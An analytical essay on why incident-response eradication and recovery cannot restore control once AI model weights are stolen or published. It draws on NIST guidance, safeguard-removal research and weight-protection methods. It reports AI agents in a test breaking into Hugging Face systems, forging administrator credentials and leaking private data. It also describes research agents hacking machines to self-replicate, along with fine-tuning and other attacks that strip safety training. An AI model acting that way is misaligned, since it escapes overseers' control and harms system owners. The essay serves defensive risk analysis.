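# Eradication, recovery and AI model weights that cannot be recalled

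## Model weights and how they leave a developer's control

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the model text, measures how far its predictions miss, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. The weights therefore hold what the model has learned. Although the report puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, copying the finished file costs almost nothing.

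After a break-in, an organisation's responders try to contain the incident, remove the cause and restore the affected systems to a condition they trust. They can do this for machines they control, but if someone has copied the weights of a dangerous model, or the developer has published them, the copies are on other people's machines.

### Running and changing a model

Running a model's weights takes software, which is freely available, and hardware with enough memory to hold them all. The memory needed is roughly the number of weights times the space each one takes. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published, has 405 billion weights. They fill about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each, or about 405 at 8 bits, a coarser rounding that loses some accuracy. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that the 16-bit version needs at least eleven Nvidia H100s, data-centre processors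 with 80 gigabytes of memory that cost about $25,000 each, and that the 8-bit version needs eight. The processors cost about $275,000 for the 16-bit version and $200,000 for the 8-bit one, before servers and electricity. Handling the longest inputs the model accepts takes a twelfth H100, which raises the 16-bit cost to $300,000. DeepSeek v3, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, needs eight of the newer H200s, which cost about $256,000 in total.

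These prices are from early 2025 and apply to very large models. A personal computer can run a model with 8 billion weights that DeepSeek made by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. Holders of larger models can rent the same processors from cloud companies instead of buying them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that the risk from the largest published models lies mainly with well-resourced actors, because serving and altering them takes money and expertise. That seems right for a lone amateur, but a few hundred thousand dollars is a modest obstacle for a company, a state or a well-funded criminal group, and renting lowers it further.

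A holder can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples that the holder chooses. This changes the weights and with them the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than the original training because it starts from weights that are already trained. Solaiman and colleagues report that fine-tuning all of Llama 3.1 405B takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, about four times what running it takes, and that narrower methods, which adjust only a small set of numbers, need fewer resources. People fine-tune models to handle minority languages, draft legal documents or take medical notes. The same technique can train a model to stop refusing harmful requests.

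### Hosted models and outside copies

Most users work with a hosted model, which runs on servers the developer controls and answers requests sent through an app or programming interface. These users never have access to the weights. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, but the developer keeps the altered weights.

According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts its model can monitor use, limit its rate, spot anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. Anthropic, which makes Claude, used several of these controls in 2026 after it found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the company banned and reported the accounts and used what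 it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic could see the misuse because the requests came through its own system.

An outside copy is a copy of the weights held by someone the developer does not control. The developer cannot log its use, patch it, restrict it or withdraw it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Its gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight model, meaning that OpenAI published the weights for anyone to download. Users were downloading it more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main public repository for such models. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published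 a corrected version, but nobody with the old file would have had to switch.

Licences are a weak substitute for these controls. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's published models were used for Chinese military purposes, although the licence forbade it.

When a developer releases a model's weights, whoever holds them gains the control that the developer gives up. Someone who runs a model locally can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and nobody else can change that copy or switch it off. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (models that act through software tools) broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. CBS News reports that when Hugging Face investigated, the guardrails on advanced closed models blocked its reverse engineering as a suspected attack, so the company used open-weight models instead. That month, more than 70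 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers in a letter not to prohibit open weights, while acknowledging that the risks are real.

### Safeguards in the weights and around them

Developers train some safeguards against misuse into a model's weights, for example by teaching the model to refuse certain requests or by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. They run other safeguards around the model as separate programs and procedures, such as filters that screen requests and answers, identity checks on customers, monitoring for patterns of abuse, and account bans.

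An outside copy of the weights includes nothing from the surrounding layer, because none of that layer is in the file. A developer can publish a filter along with the weights, but Casper and colleagues call such tools "trivial" for a holder to disable, since the holder can run the model without the filter. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which sorts safeguards by how much control of the deployment they require, likewise finds that neither access rules nor controls on inputs and outputs can constrain someone who has the weights. A company that hosts a model can also add a watermark to whatever the model generates, but a local copy runs without that step.

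A downloaded copy of a model keeps its trained-in safeguards. It refuses much of what the original model refused until the holder changes it, which fine-tuning makes possible.

How much protection a copy of a model keeps depends on where its developer put the safeguards. A company that plans to publish a model can test it without external safeguards, as holders will have it, and decide against release. A company that hosts its model has less reason to test it this way, because its filters and monitoring provide some of the protection. If someone steals that model's weights, the thief gets the model without those protections. Bengio and colleagues similarly write that stolen weights would pose the same kinds of risk as published ones, but potentially without any of the mitigations.

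### Three routes out

A developer can publish a model's weights by posting them for download. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats this as the critical boundary, because afterwards the developer can neither revoke access nor monitor use. Anyone may hold a copy, including people who got it from another downloader. The developer knows what it released and when, but download counts are a poor measure of how many people have the model, because one user may download it many times and one download may supply a whole organisation.

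A joint report in November 2026 showed how little is known about who holds open model weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that Chinese open-weight models were widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. The committees could name some users, including Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. But all three companies had briefed the lawmakers on how they used the models, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), and few holders with harmful purposes would volunteer such a briefing.

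Model weights can be stolen by an intruder who copies them from a hosted model, or leaked by someone with legitimate access. At first there may be only one new holder. If that holder posts the file, the result resembles publication, except that the developer didn't choose it. The developer may not know the weights were copied, because the original stays in place and the service keeps running.

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. In a Reuters story from autumn 2026, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Alper reports few known cases. The story covers Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman and senior member of the House committee on China, who had to write to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access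 their weights. The thin public record is weak evidence that thefts are rare, since a victim may not notice one and need not announce it. Bengio and colleagues also cite research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

Insiders are another concern. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* describes staff complaints, some made before ChatGPT's release, that outsiders could obtain sensitive information about the company's technology with relative ease. In October 2026 the US Justice Department charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, though the alleged eavesdropping did not involve weights. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security against insiders, criminals and states.

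Other incidents resemble theft of weights but do not involve copying them. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese companies of training their own models on the outputs of American ones, which produces new models with their own weights. Other incidents involve unauthorised use of a hosted model. In April 2026 Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private chat group had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to the report, they were still using it. They had access to a running model, not its weights, and a developer that finds such users can shut them out.

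**A model copying itself.** *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an AI agent deploying a complete working replica of itself, with weights, code and the software to run them, on other machines without human supervision. In the tests behind *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), agents broke into another machine, transferred model weights to it and started a working copy there. Researchers had set up the target machines for the tests, so the results are little guide to how agents would fare against a leading developer's defences. If a model did copy itself this way, the owner of the machine might hold its weights without knowing that it was running there.

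The July 2026 incident gives some indication of whether a developer would know if its weights had left its control, although the agents involved were looking for answers to a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message on the agents' improvised message board to 12 May and their first unintended internet access to 26 May. One internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not learn how significant it was. The alert that set off the full investigation came on 19 July, and OpenAI then quarantined the weights of the model chiefly responsible. If a copy of those weights had gone out before then, the quarantine would have covered only the files OpenAI still held.

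### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists classify the damage from an incident by which of three properties it affects. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read information, integrity means that nobody has altered data or systems without authority, and availability means that systems work when users need them. The July incident damaged all three. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out Artifactory, the service from which OpenAI's researchers install software packages, which was a loss of availability. On 13 July agents obtained Artifactory's signing key and used it to forge administrator credentials, which compromised integrity. Agents also breached confidentiality by copying private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

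OpenAI had Artifactory running again by 8 July. A forged credential stops working once the owner replaces the key behind it. The evaluation data is a harder case because taking down the public dataset doesn't delete any copies downloaded before then.

When someone copies a model without permission, the developer loses confidentiality, but integrity and availability are unaffected because the developer's own file is intact and its service still runs. Deliberate publication is not a breach, since the developer chose to give up confidentiality, but if the model later proves dangerous, the developer cannot recall those copies either.

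Incident response is supposed to end with systems restored to a state their owner has reason to trust. Can it end that way when the weights of a dangerous model have left the developer's control? If not, what can responders still do, and how much harm would that prevent?

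## What eradication and recovery to a known-good state require

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes guidelines on how federal agencies should handle computer security incidents. Companies may follow them voluntarily. NIST uses the statutory definition of an incident, which is an event that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems without lawful authority, or that breaks security law or policy. Its main guideline on incident response is Special Publication 800-61. In April 2025, Revision 3 replaced Revision 2, which dated from August 2012.

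### Four phases, then six functions

Revision 2 of NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* divides incident response into four phases. During preparation, an organisation sets up the people, policies and tools it will need. During detection and analysis, staff look for signs of an attack in alerts, logs and user reports, decide whether an incident has occurred, and work out which systems it affects and how it is happening. NIST warns that detection may be the hardest part, because possible warning signs can number thousands or millions a day and many are false. The third phase combines containment, eradication and recovery. In the last phase, post-incident activity, everyone involved meets to discuss what happened, and the organisation uses the lessons to prepare for the next incident.

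By 2025 NIST considered its four-phase cycle out of date. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) write in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* that when NIST drew up the cycle, incidents were relatively rare and organisations usually recovered within a day or two, so a separate team could work through it now and then. Incidents are now frequent, and recovery often takes weeks or months. Revision 3 therefore uses the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a general scheme for managing security risk. Govern, Identify and Protect cover the standing work that prevents some incidents and prepares for the rest. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Organisations can apply lessons at any time through a part of Identify called Improvement.

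| Phase in Revision 2 (2012) | Functions in Revision 3 (2025) |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect |
| Detection and analysis | Detect; Identify (Improvement) |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond; Recover; Identify (Improvement) |
| Post-incident activity | Identify (Improvement) |

Nelson and colleagues left out most of the practical instruction because techniques change too often and vary too much between organisations to cover in one fixed document. They point readers to other material, including incident and vulnerability playbooks from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and tell organisations to use whichever lifecycle suits them best. Revision 2 therefore still describes the steps more fully, although NIST has superseded it.

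### What responders remove and what they restore

Responders usually begin with containment, which means shutting a system down, disconnecting it from the network or disabling some of its functions. This stops the incident from spreading and gives them time to plan. NIST described eradication in 2012 as eliminating the components of the incident. Responders delete malware, disable accounts the attacker has taken over, and find and fix every vulnerability the attacker exploited. This requires identifying all the affected machines "within the organization". Some incidents need no eradication, and in others responders do it during recovery.

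In recovery, administrators return systems to normal operation, confirm that they are working normally and fix any weaknesses that would let a similar attack succeed. NIST lists restoring systems from clean backups, rebuilding them from scratch, replacing compromised files with clean versions, installing patches, changing passwords and tightening security at the edge of the network. After a large incident, recovery may take months. NIST advises making quick, valuable changes in the first days and weeks and leaving infrastructure changes until later. Because attackers often return to a target they have successfully attacked, recovery also tends to involve heavier logging and monitoring.

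Under RS.MI-02, the Revision 3 code for the outcome "Incidents are eradicated", Nelson and colleagues start from a much broader definition, that eradication "refers to mitigating an incident's effects". On its own, that would let responders report an incident as eradicated when they had reduced the damage but removed nothing. The rest of the entry repeats the 2012 list nearly word for word. It describes the purpose as eliminating "persistence mechanisms and entry points", meaning the ways an attacker stays in a system and the ways in, and recommends identifying all affected machines and services within the organisation. Responders need this narrower definition to establish whether the cause has gone.

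For recovery, Nelson and colleagues repeat the earlier methods and add one for intrusions by highly sophisticated attackers whose full tactics remain unknown. In those cases it may be necessary to replace the hardware of every compromised system. Three further items set out what a finished recovery involves:

- RC.RP-03 covers the material that responders restore from. They check backups and other restoration assets for traces of the attacker, file corruption and other faults before using them.
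- RC.RP-05 covers the restored systems. Responders check these for traces of the attacker too, fix the root causes of the incident, and verify that the restoration was correct and adequate before putting anything back online.
- RC.RP-06 covers the end of the process. The organisation declares recovery over on the basis of criteria, and writes a report on the incident, the actions taken and the lessons learned.

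By these tests, a server that runs perfectly but still contains an account the attacker created has not recovered.

### The phrase "known good"

Practitioners often describe the aim of eradication and recovery as a return to a known-good state. Google, for example, writes in its guidance on recovering from attacks that getting systems back to "a known good state" takes the expertise of people who work with them every day. NIST instead refers to "clean" backups and "normal" operations in the eradication and recovery passages of both revisions of SP 800-61.

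NIST's separate manual on recovery, *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery* (Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues, 2016), also uses the phrase "known good state" repeatedly. Revision 3 still refers readers to the manual. In its fictional example of a data breach, the organisation has practised restoring its key systems "from known good states". After the breach, the team uses the timeline of the attack to determine the last known good state of the data. It ends the recovery when staff determine that the data is back in a known good state, that they have fixed the vulnerabilities and that the attacker has gone.

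A system is in a known-good state when responders have evidence that it is free of the attacker's changes. The evidence might be a log that dates the start of the intrusion, along with a backup made before then. It might also come from file integrity software, which records a checksum (a short value computed from a file's contents) for each important file. If someone alters a file, its new checksum will almost certainly differ from the recorded one.

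Organisations need not reach a known-good state all at once. Bartock and colleagues describe recovery as a gradient, with different systems at different stages, and accept that an organisation may run at reduced capacity for a time.

### A ransomware attack, from first alert to restored files

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts an organisation's files and demands payment for the key to decrypt them. *Data Confidentiality*, a NIST practice guide on data breaches (Fisher, Craft and colleagues, 2024), describes a typical attack. An employee mistypes the address of the company's email provider and lands on an attacker's copy of the login page. The page records the employee's credentials and forwards the employee to the real site, as though they had mistyped their password. Later the attacker logs in as the employee, downloads ransomware and runs it.

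Suppose the company backs up its files every night, and the attacker first logs in on a Monday and runs the ransomware that Thursday, encrypting the files without copying them.

Staff notice the attack on Thursday, when messages demanding payment appear on their screens. Earlier signs included the employee's trouble with the account and traffic to a web address very like the company's own. Responders find the Monday login in the login records, then search the company's other machines for the same traces, since an infected machine they overlook could restart the attack. Before full recovery starts, Bartock and colleagues want investigators to know what the attacker is after, or at least to have a specialist confirm that this is not apparent. They also want investigators to be highly confident about whether and how the attacker keeps access to the network. They concede that a ransom deadline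 may force a team to start with incomplete information.

To contain the attack, responders disconnect the infected machines and disable the employee's account. Disconnecting a machine can itself destroy data. NIST describes a malicious program that regularly contacts another machine and, if the contact fails, overwrites or encrypts everything on the disk. The company's backups are safe from this because they are not connected to anything. CISA's *Ransomware Guide* recommends keeping backups of critical data offline and encrypted, and regularly testing that they are available and intact.

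Eradication comes next. The team wipes the infected machines, removes any malware it finds elsewhere, and resets every password the attacker could have seen. The attacker needed only a password to log in, so to close the way in, the company now requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

The team then has to choose a backup. Wednesday night's contains the most recent work, but the company made it two days after the attacker got in, so it may contain something the attacker left behind. Sunday night's is older than the first fraudulent login but lacks everything staff did from Monday onwards. A sensible team would rebuild the machines from original installation files, take system settings from Sunday's backup, and take documents from Wednesday's after checking them for malware. Whatever staff wrote on Thursday is probably lost.

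Systems also need to be restored in the right order. Bartock and colleagues note that an organisation often has to restore the server that checks users' identities before the file and messaging services that depend on it. The team tests each restored system, asks the departments that use it to confirm that it works, and watches for the attacker's return before declaring the recovery complete. In a ransomware scenario they describe, the organisation has a policy of not paying, because payment encourages more such attacks and may not produce the decryption key. A good backup makes it possible to follow that policy and still recover the data.

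### Four conditions behind a full recovery

The company got its files back because four conditions held. The steps NIST recommends depend on these conditions, though NIST does not list them.

First, the company had a trusted reference, a backup from before the intrusion that the attacker had not been able to tamper with. Without one, the team could still have rebuilt its machines from the clean copies that software makers keep of their programs, but nobody else keeps clean copies of the company's own documents. A backup is not a trusted reference if the attacker was inside for longer than the company keeps its backups, or if nobody can tell when the intrusion began.

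The team could also list what the attack had affected. To make such a list possible, Bartock and colleagues recommend that organisations keep an inventory of their people, processes and technology, and the dependencies among them, before an incident occurs. Nelson and colleagues warn that responders who search superficially may underestimate an incident and let it continue indefinitely on machines they never examined. An organisation can sometimes finish recovering without a complete list. For example, it may be impractical to work out which stored copies of virtual machines the attacker compromised. Bartock and colleagues suggest that the organisation can put controls in place to detect an affected copy automatically in future, and then declare the recovery finished. This works because anyone who starts one of those copies does so on the organisation's own network, where the controls can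 detect it.

Third, responders controlled everything on the list. They could disconnect, wipe and rebuild a machine without anyone else's agreement. In their data breach example, Bartock and colleagues describe the goal as full eradication of the adversary and "exclusive control of the operational environment". Some of that control can come through agreements. Nelson and colleagues suggest authorising internet and cloud providers in advance to carry out some eradication on an organisation's behalf. Fisher and colleagues illustrate the limits of control with a lost laptop, which the company can wipe remotely if it tries to reconnect to the company's network. If it never does, the company may be unable to find out whether anyone has read the data on it.

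Finally, undoing the change ended the harm, apart from the lost day's work and the cost of the interruption. Staff had been unable to read their files, and restoring the files fixed that.

Suppose instead that the attacker had copied the files before encrypting them and was threatening to publish them. The recovery would still clean the machines, restore the files and get the company running normally, but the attacker would still have the copies. The last three conditions would fail because the company could neither trace nor delete those copies. Fisher and colleagues describe the same limit in their ransomware scenario, which they assume ends in data theft. They write that the system they built has no technical means for "literal recovery of the stolen data".

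Some thefts are less serious than this. A stolen password, like the credentials forged in the July incident at OpenAI, is useless once the company stops accepting it. Fisher and colleagues also point out that a thief cannot effectively use data that was encrypted before the breach, though this assumes the thief does not also have the key. A company has no way to disable a customer's medical history or a working file of model weights after it is stolen.

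### Incidents with no recovery

NIST made clear in 2012 that the lifecycle does not assume recovery is always possible. Revision 2 tells responders to rank incidents by three factors. Functional impact is the effect on the organisation's services. Information impact is the effect on its data, such as a privacy breach or the loss of proprietary information. Recoverability is the time and resources needed to recover, for which NIST suggests four categories.

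| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Regular | The organisation can predict the recovery time with its existing resources |
| Supplemented | The organisation can predict the recovery time with additional resources |
| Extended | Nobody can predict the recovery time; the organisation needs additional resources and outside help |
| Not Recoverable | Recovery is not possible, for example because someone has taken sensitive data and posted it publicly; launch an investigation |

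When recovery is impossible, NIST sees no sense in spending limited resources on a long handling process unless the aim is to prevent a similar incident. If an attacker has stolen and posted gigabytes of sensitive data, NIST suggests that the team may hand part of the work to a "more strategic-level team", which would develop a strategy for preventing future breaches and a plan for alerting the people or organisations whose data the attacker took.

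The section on eradication and recovery has no steps for incidents in this category, and the table gives no purpose for the investigation. Investigators could establish how the attacker got in, which would help prevent the next theft. They could also try to find out who has the data, but a few pages later NIST warns that tracing an attacking machine can be "time-consuming and futile" and can distract responders from limiting the damage. That is good advice when the damage is on the organisation's own machines. When an attacker has taken a copy, the attacker's identity matters much more, because any attempt to get the copy back has to start with finding out who took it.

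Under NIST's guidance, a grave theft of data can pass from the people who handle emergencies to people whose main task is planning for the future. It makes sense for a team with a queue of incidents to work first on those where effort will restore something, and NIST's ideal candidate for immediate action is an incident with a high functional impact that takes little effort to recover from. A theft of important data may do far more damage but leave the team nothing to restore.

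Fisher and colleagues write that in earlier NIST projects on data integrity, recovery could mean rolling the data back to a point before the attacker altered it. After a loss of confidentiality, there is no process to "undo" the effects and "no guaranteed method by which to get all copies of the data back". The organisation and the people affected are left with non-technical mitigations for the financial, reputational and other consequences, though the organisation can also use the lessons to make technical improvements against future breaches.

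A system built in a laboratory from commercial products detects breaches, logs activity, restricts accounts and protects data. Its designers say it does not cover non-technical measures such as legal requirements, company policies, public relations and standard operating procedures after a loss of confidentiality. In nearly all of their seven scenarios, recovery amounts to using logs to establish what data was exposed and whom to tell. The exception is an email sent by accident to the wrong colleague, which the system may block or remove automatically because both people are on the company's own network.

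In the data breach example in Bartock and colleagues, an attacker has taken subscribers' personal and credit card information. The team rebuilds the affected servers, cleans up the stolen login credentials, turns on encryption in the database and confirms "that restoration has fully occurred". That is accurate for the organisation's systems, but the attacker still has the subscribers' details. The organisation can offer those subscribers notification, extra customer support staff and credit monitoring, a service that watches for fraud in a person's name. Elsewhere, Bartock and colleagues suggest that an organisation might determine a "point of no return", but they mean an event so severe that the organisation is no longer financially viable, which is a different problem from a file that nobody can get back.

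Revision 3 drops the table. Nelson and colleagues mention recoverability only as one of six example factors for ranking incidents, alongside the importance of the affected asset and what responders know about the attacker. The federal definition of incident response that they quote covers "remediation or mitigation", so a response that only reduces harm still counts as incident response. For data breaches, they mostly give advice about communication. They recommend that organisations notify affected third parties as laws and contracts require, notify law enforcement and regulators when the organisation's plans call for it, and explain publicly what they are doing to recover and to prevent a recurrence. One recommendation is to follow the organisation's breach notification procedures "for recovering from a data breach incident", which seems to equate notification with recovery.

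Notifying people that their personal data was stolen does some good. A customer who learns that a thief has their card number can make the number worthless by cancelling the card, which the company that lost the data cannot do. This works only if the company knows whom to warn, and it usually does because the stolen records contain customers' names. NIST's 2012 outreach plan is for the people and organisations whose data the attacker took. Other kinds of stolen file may not name the people at risk, and a warning may give them nothing to cancel.

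## Why copied weights cannot be brought back to a known-good state

A developer whose weights someone has copied does not meet all the conditions that let the company in the ransomware example recover. It still has the file, so a backup gives it nothing it lacks. The argument that no response can restore the earlier situation has four premises:

1. Copying leaves the original intact, so what the developer loses is exclusive possession.
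2. A copy runs without contact with the developer.
3. Nobody can list the copies.
4. Whoever holds a copy can remove the safeguards that the developer trained into it.

To regain exclusive possession of the weights, responders would have to delete every outside copy or disable them all remotely. They cannot delete copies they cannot find or switch off a model that runs without its developer. They might settle for surviving copies that still refuse dangerous requests, but holders can undo the refusals. On this argument, nothing responders can do restores the situation before the copying.

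The conclusion follows if all four premises are true of the model. The premises describe how developers usually store, protect and train models today, and some are more certain than others.

### What the developer can still recover

An intruder who has copied a model may still have a working account, hidden malware or an unpatched flaw to return through. The developer has to find and remove these, and the ordinary steps for any break-in can bring its own network back to a known-good state. The developer also needs to check the original weights, because someone who could read the file may also have been able to change it. Casper and colleagues warn that people who alter a model can insert backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. A developer that recorded a checksum when training finished can compare it with the checksum of the file on its servers, and restore a clean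 backup if the two differ.

Eradication does nothing about the stolen copy, but it protects what the intruder has not yet taken, such as the next model in training and its code. In 2012, NIST advised against a long handling process for unrecoverable incidents, except for work that prevents similar incidents. Eradication after a theft of weights falls under that exception. If the developer published the weights deliberately, there is no intruder and nothing to eradicate.

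How much the loss of exclusive possession matters depends on what other people already have. Bengio and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for the danger a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. A theft adds little to what criminals can do if an equally capable model is free to download, but it adds a great deal if the stolen model is far ahead of anything public. Bengio and colleagues also caution that small increases in marginal risk across releases can add up to a substantial increase in total risk.

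### Weights that need permission to run

A copied model can run without its developer's involvement because developers normally store and publish weights in a form that ordinary software can read. They could instead encrypt the weights, which would make a stolen copy useless without the key.

Encrypting the stored file gives the weights only partial protection. Processors need the decrypted numbers to answer a request, so on ordinary hardware a hosted model's weights stay readable in memory for as long as the service runs. An intruder who controls those machines can copy the weights from memory or look for the decryption key.

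Hardware locking would make stolen weights harder to use. It ties a model to particular secure chips, which check that they have permission to run it, so a thief without an approved chip could not run the model. Companies already use similar locks for ordinary software, but Casper and colleagues consider the idea immature for AI models. They see the need for specialised hardware as a significant barrier, say smaller developers may be unable to afford it, and expect the method to help at best in niche applications. They were assessing it as a step towards open release, where users would need the right chips in their own computers. A developer that hosts its model chooses its own hardware, so locking may be more practical against theft than their assessment suggests, though they offer no evidence on that use.

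With homomorphic encryption, a method of computing on data without decrypting it, a developer could release an encrypted model and keep the exclusive ability to encrypt users' inputs for it. Every request on every copy would then depend on the developer. Existing tools can handle models with tens of millions of weights, less than one four-thousandth of the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

A developer could keep part of the model on its own servers and let users hold the rest. The part in users' hands would not work alone, but attackers can try to reconstruct what is missing. Casper and colleagues report that this is easy when the model and the hidden part are small, and that how much harder it gets with size is poorly understood. Splitting a model also slows it down, because a language model writes its answer piece by piece and each piece needs an exchange with the server.

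A developer has to put all of these methods in place before a copy leaves its systems. None of them helps with models that people have already downloaded, because the developer cannot encrypt a file on someone else's disk.

### One thief or many downloaders

Nobody can list all the copies of a published model, but after a theft there may be only one stolen copy. A state that steals a model for its intelligence service or its own companies has good reasons to guard it, because publishing the file would give the model to its rivals and might expose the theft. Amateurs and small criminal groups would gain nothing from a copy the state kept to itself. The victim's government might also know whom to accuse, and could apply sanctions or negotiate.

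Responders may know that the state holds the only stolen copy and still have no control over it. If the state agreed to delete the copy, nobody could verify that it had, because a duplicate of the whole model fits on a single portable drive. The copy could also leak or be stolen again, even though the state guards it.

Forensic tools can help to establish where a model came from. Some use a watermark built into the weights, which can identify a model or even a single instance of it. A company that marked each internal copy differently could work out which one had leaked. Others test statistically whether two models were trained independently. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that people can get round these techniques with some effort, and compares their usefulness to that of fingerprints in criminal investigations. Investigators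 can use them on a suspicious model that turns up on a public website, but not to find a copy that runs on a private machine and never appears in public.

### How long trained-in safeguards last

Removing safeguards is already common. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable them. Removal is usually easy because of how developers add safeguards. They first train a model on an enormous body of text, then, in a much shorter stage, train it to refuse certain requests. The second stage changes how the model responds but leaves most of what it learned in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 study by Jain and others, which found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing capabilities. A little more fine-tuning on a related task can bring a hidden capability back.

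Researchers measure how durable a safeguard is by trying to remove it, usually counting the fine-tuning steps this takes. Each step is a small adjustment of the weights in response to a batch of examples. Standard safety training fails within dozens of steps. Some researchers have therefore developed tamper-resistant training, which may simulate attacks while the model is still learning or disrupt the model's internal processing of dangerous material.

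Designers of these defences often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defences of the same kinds last several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. Methods that hold out longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, says that dozens of training examples can undo current methods within minutes.

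Part of the gap comes from testing. Casper and colleagues point out that designers train a defence against a narrow class of attacks, and it may fail against other kinds. Studies also differ in the attacks they use, what they assume about the attacker and how they score the result. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common test to make results comparable. It applies nine tampering attacks to 21 open-weight models, some with special defences.

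*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) challenges an assumption behind many of the defences, which is that an attacker will teach the model harmful behaviour by fine-tuning it. A model trained on a large part of the internet already contains much harmful knowledge, so an attacker may only need to extract it. Kuo and colleagues attacked defended models with simple, well-known techniques that involve no fine-tuning. Across three standard collections of harmful requests, the success rate rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, so some defences still blocked most requests while others failed almost completely. Kuo and colleagues also propose a new training method that resists one of the techniques. Earlier defences did badly when outsiders tested them, so this one needs outside testing before anyone relies on it.

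O'Brien and colleagues tried removing biology relevant to biological threats from a model's training text, so that the model would never learn it and could not reveal it. Their filter first searched every document for a list of keywords. In the gentler version, a document with at least two of the words went to a small AI model, which judged whether the content was of concern. The keyword search cleared more than 90% of documents, and the filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training. A stricter version skipped the second check and removed every document the keyword search flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage.

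They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). They trained one on the unfiltered text and the others on filtered versions, then tested the models with harmless multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did much worse on these questions and showed no loss in unrelated abilities.

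O'Brien and colleagues next fine-tuned the filtered models on biothreat-related text to try to restore the knowledge. The models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. The UK AI Security Institute gives the same tenfold figure, but its staff took part in the experiment, so this is not independent confirmation.

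This is the best result so far, but it has limits. The models were small, and the researchers did not try to make them competitive with the best of their size. Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, do not know whether larger models, which learn more from fewer examples, would need heavier filtering. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. One defence added after training helped against this, but none that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack combining supplied documents with fine-tuning.

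Ten thousand training steps is also a fairly small obstacle. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, though they are unsure whether collecting suitable training text would slow an attacker down. The 300 million tokens used in the experiment equal about 0.05% of the text the models had already been trained on. Filtering might still stop an impatient amateur, but a well-funded group with its own specialists could probably restore at least some of the missing knowledge.

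Filtering seems to work best when a developer can leave out an entire scientific field. Casper and colleagues report that it does not build durable safeguards against general tendencies such as abusive language, or against knowledge of some narrow scientific topics. They also report that one version did not work for OpenAI's gpt-oss models. It is unclear whether filtering could limit hacking skills, since people who defend computer systems need much of the same knowledge.

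A developer can also assume that holders will strip the safeguards and test how dangerous the model would then be. OpenAI did this before it published the gpt-oss models. Bengio and colleagues report OpenAI's finding that even versions it had fine-tuned for harm did not reach its threshold for high capability. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported such a test before release. The test doesn't rely on safeguards, but its result can go out of date because people may later find ways to get more capability from the same weights, as they already have by giving models more time to reason.

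People who hold a copied model can cheaply remove most of its refusals, but they would need more time, data and skill to add knowledge that the developer left out. Not all of them could therefore restore every dangerous ability. The developer has to decide before training to leave that knowledge out. Doing so can make a later theft less harmful, but it gives responders nothing to do once the theft has happened.

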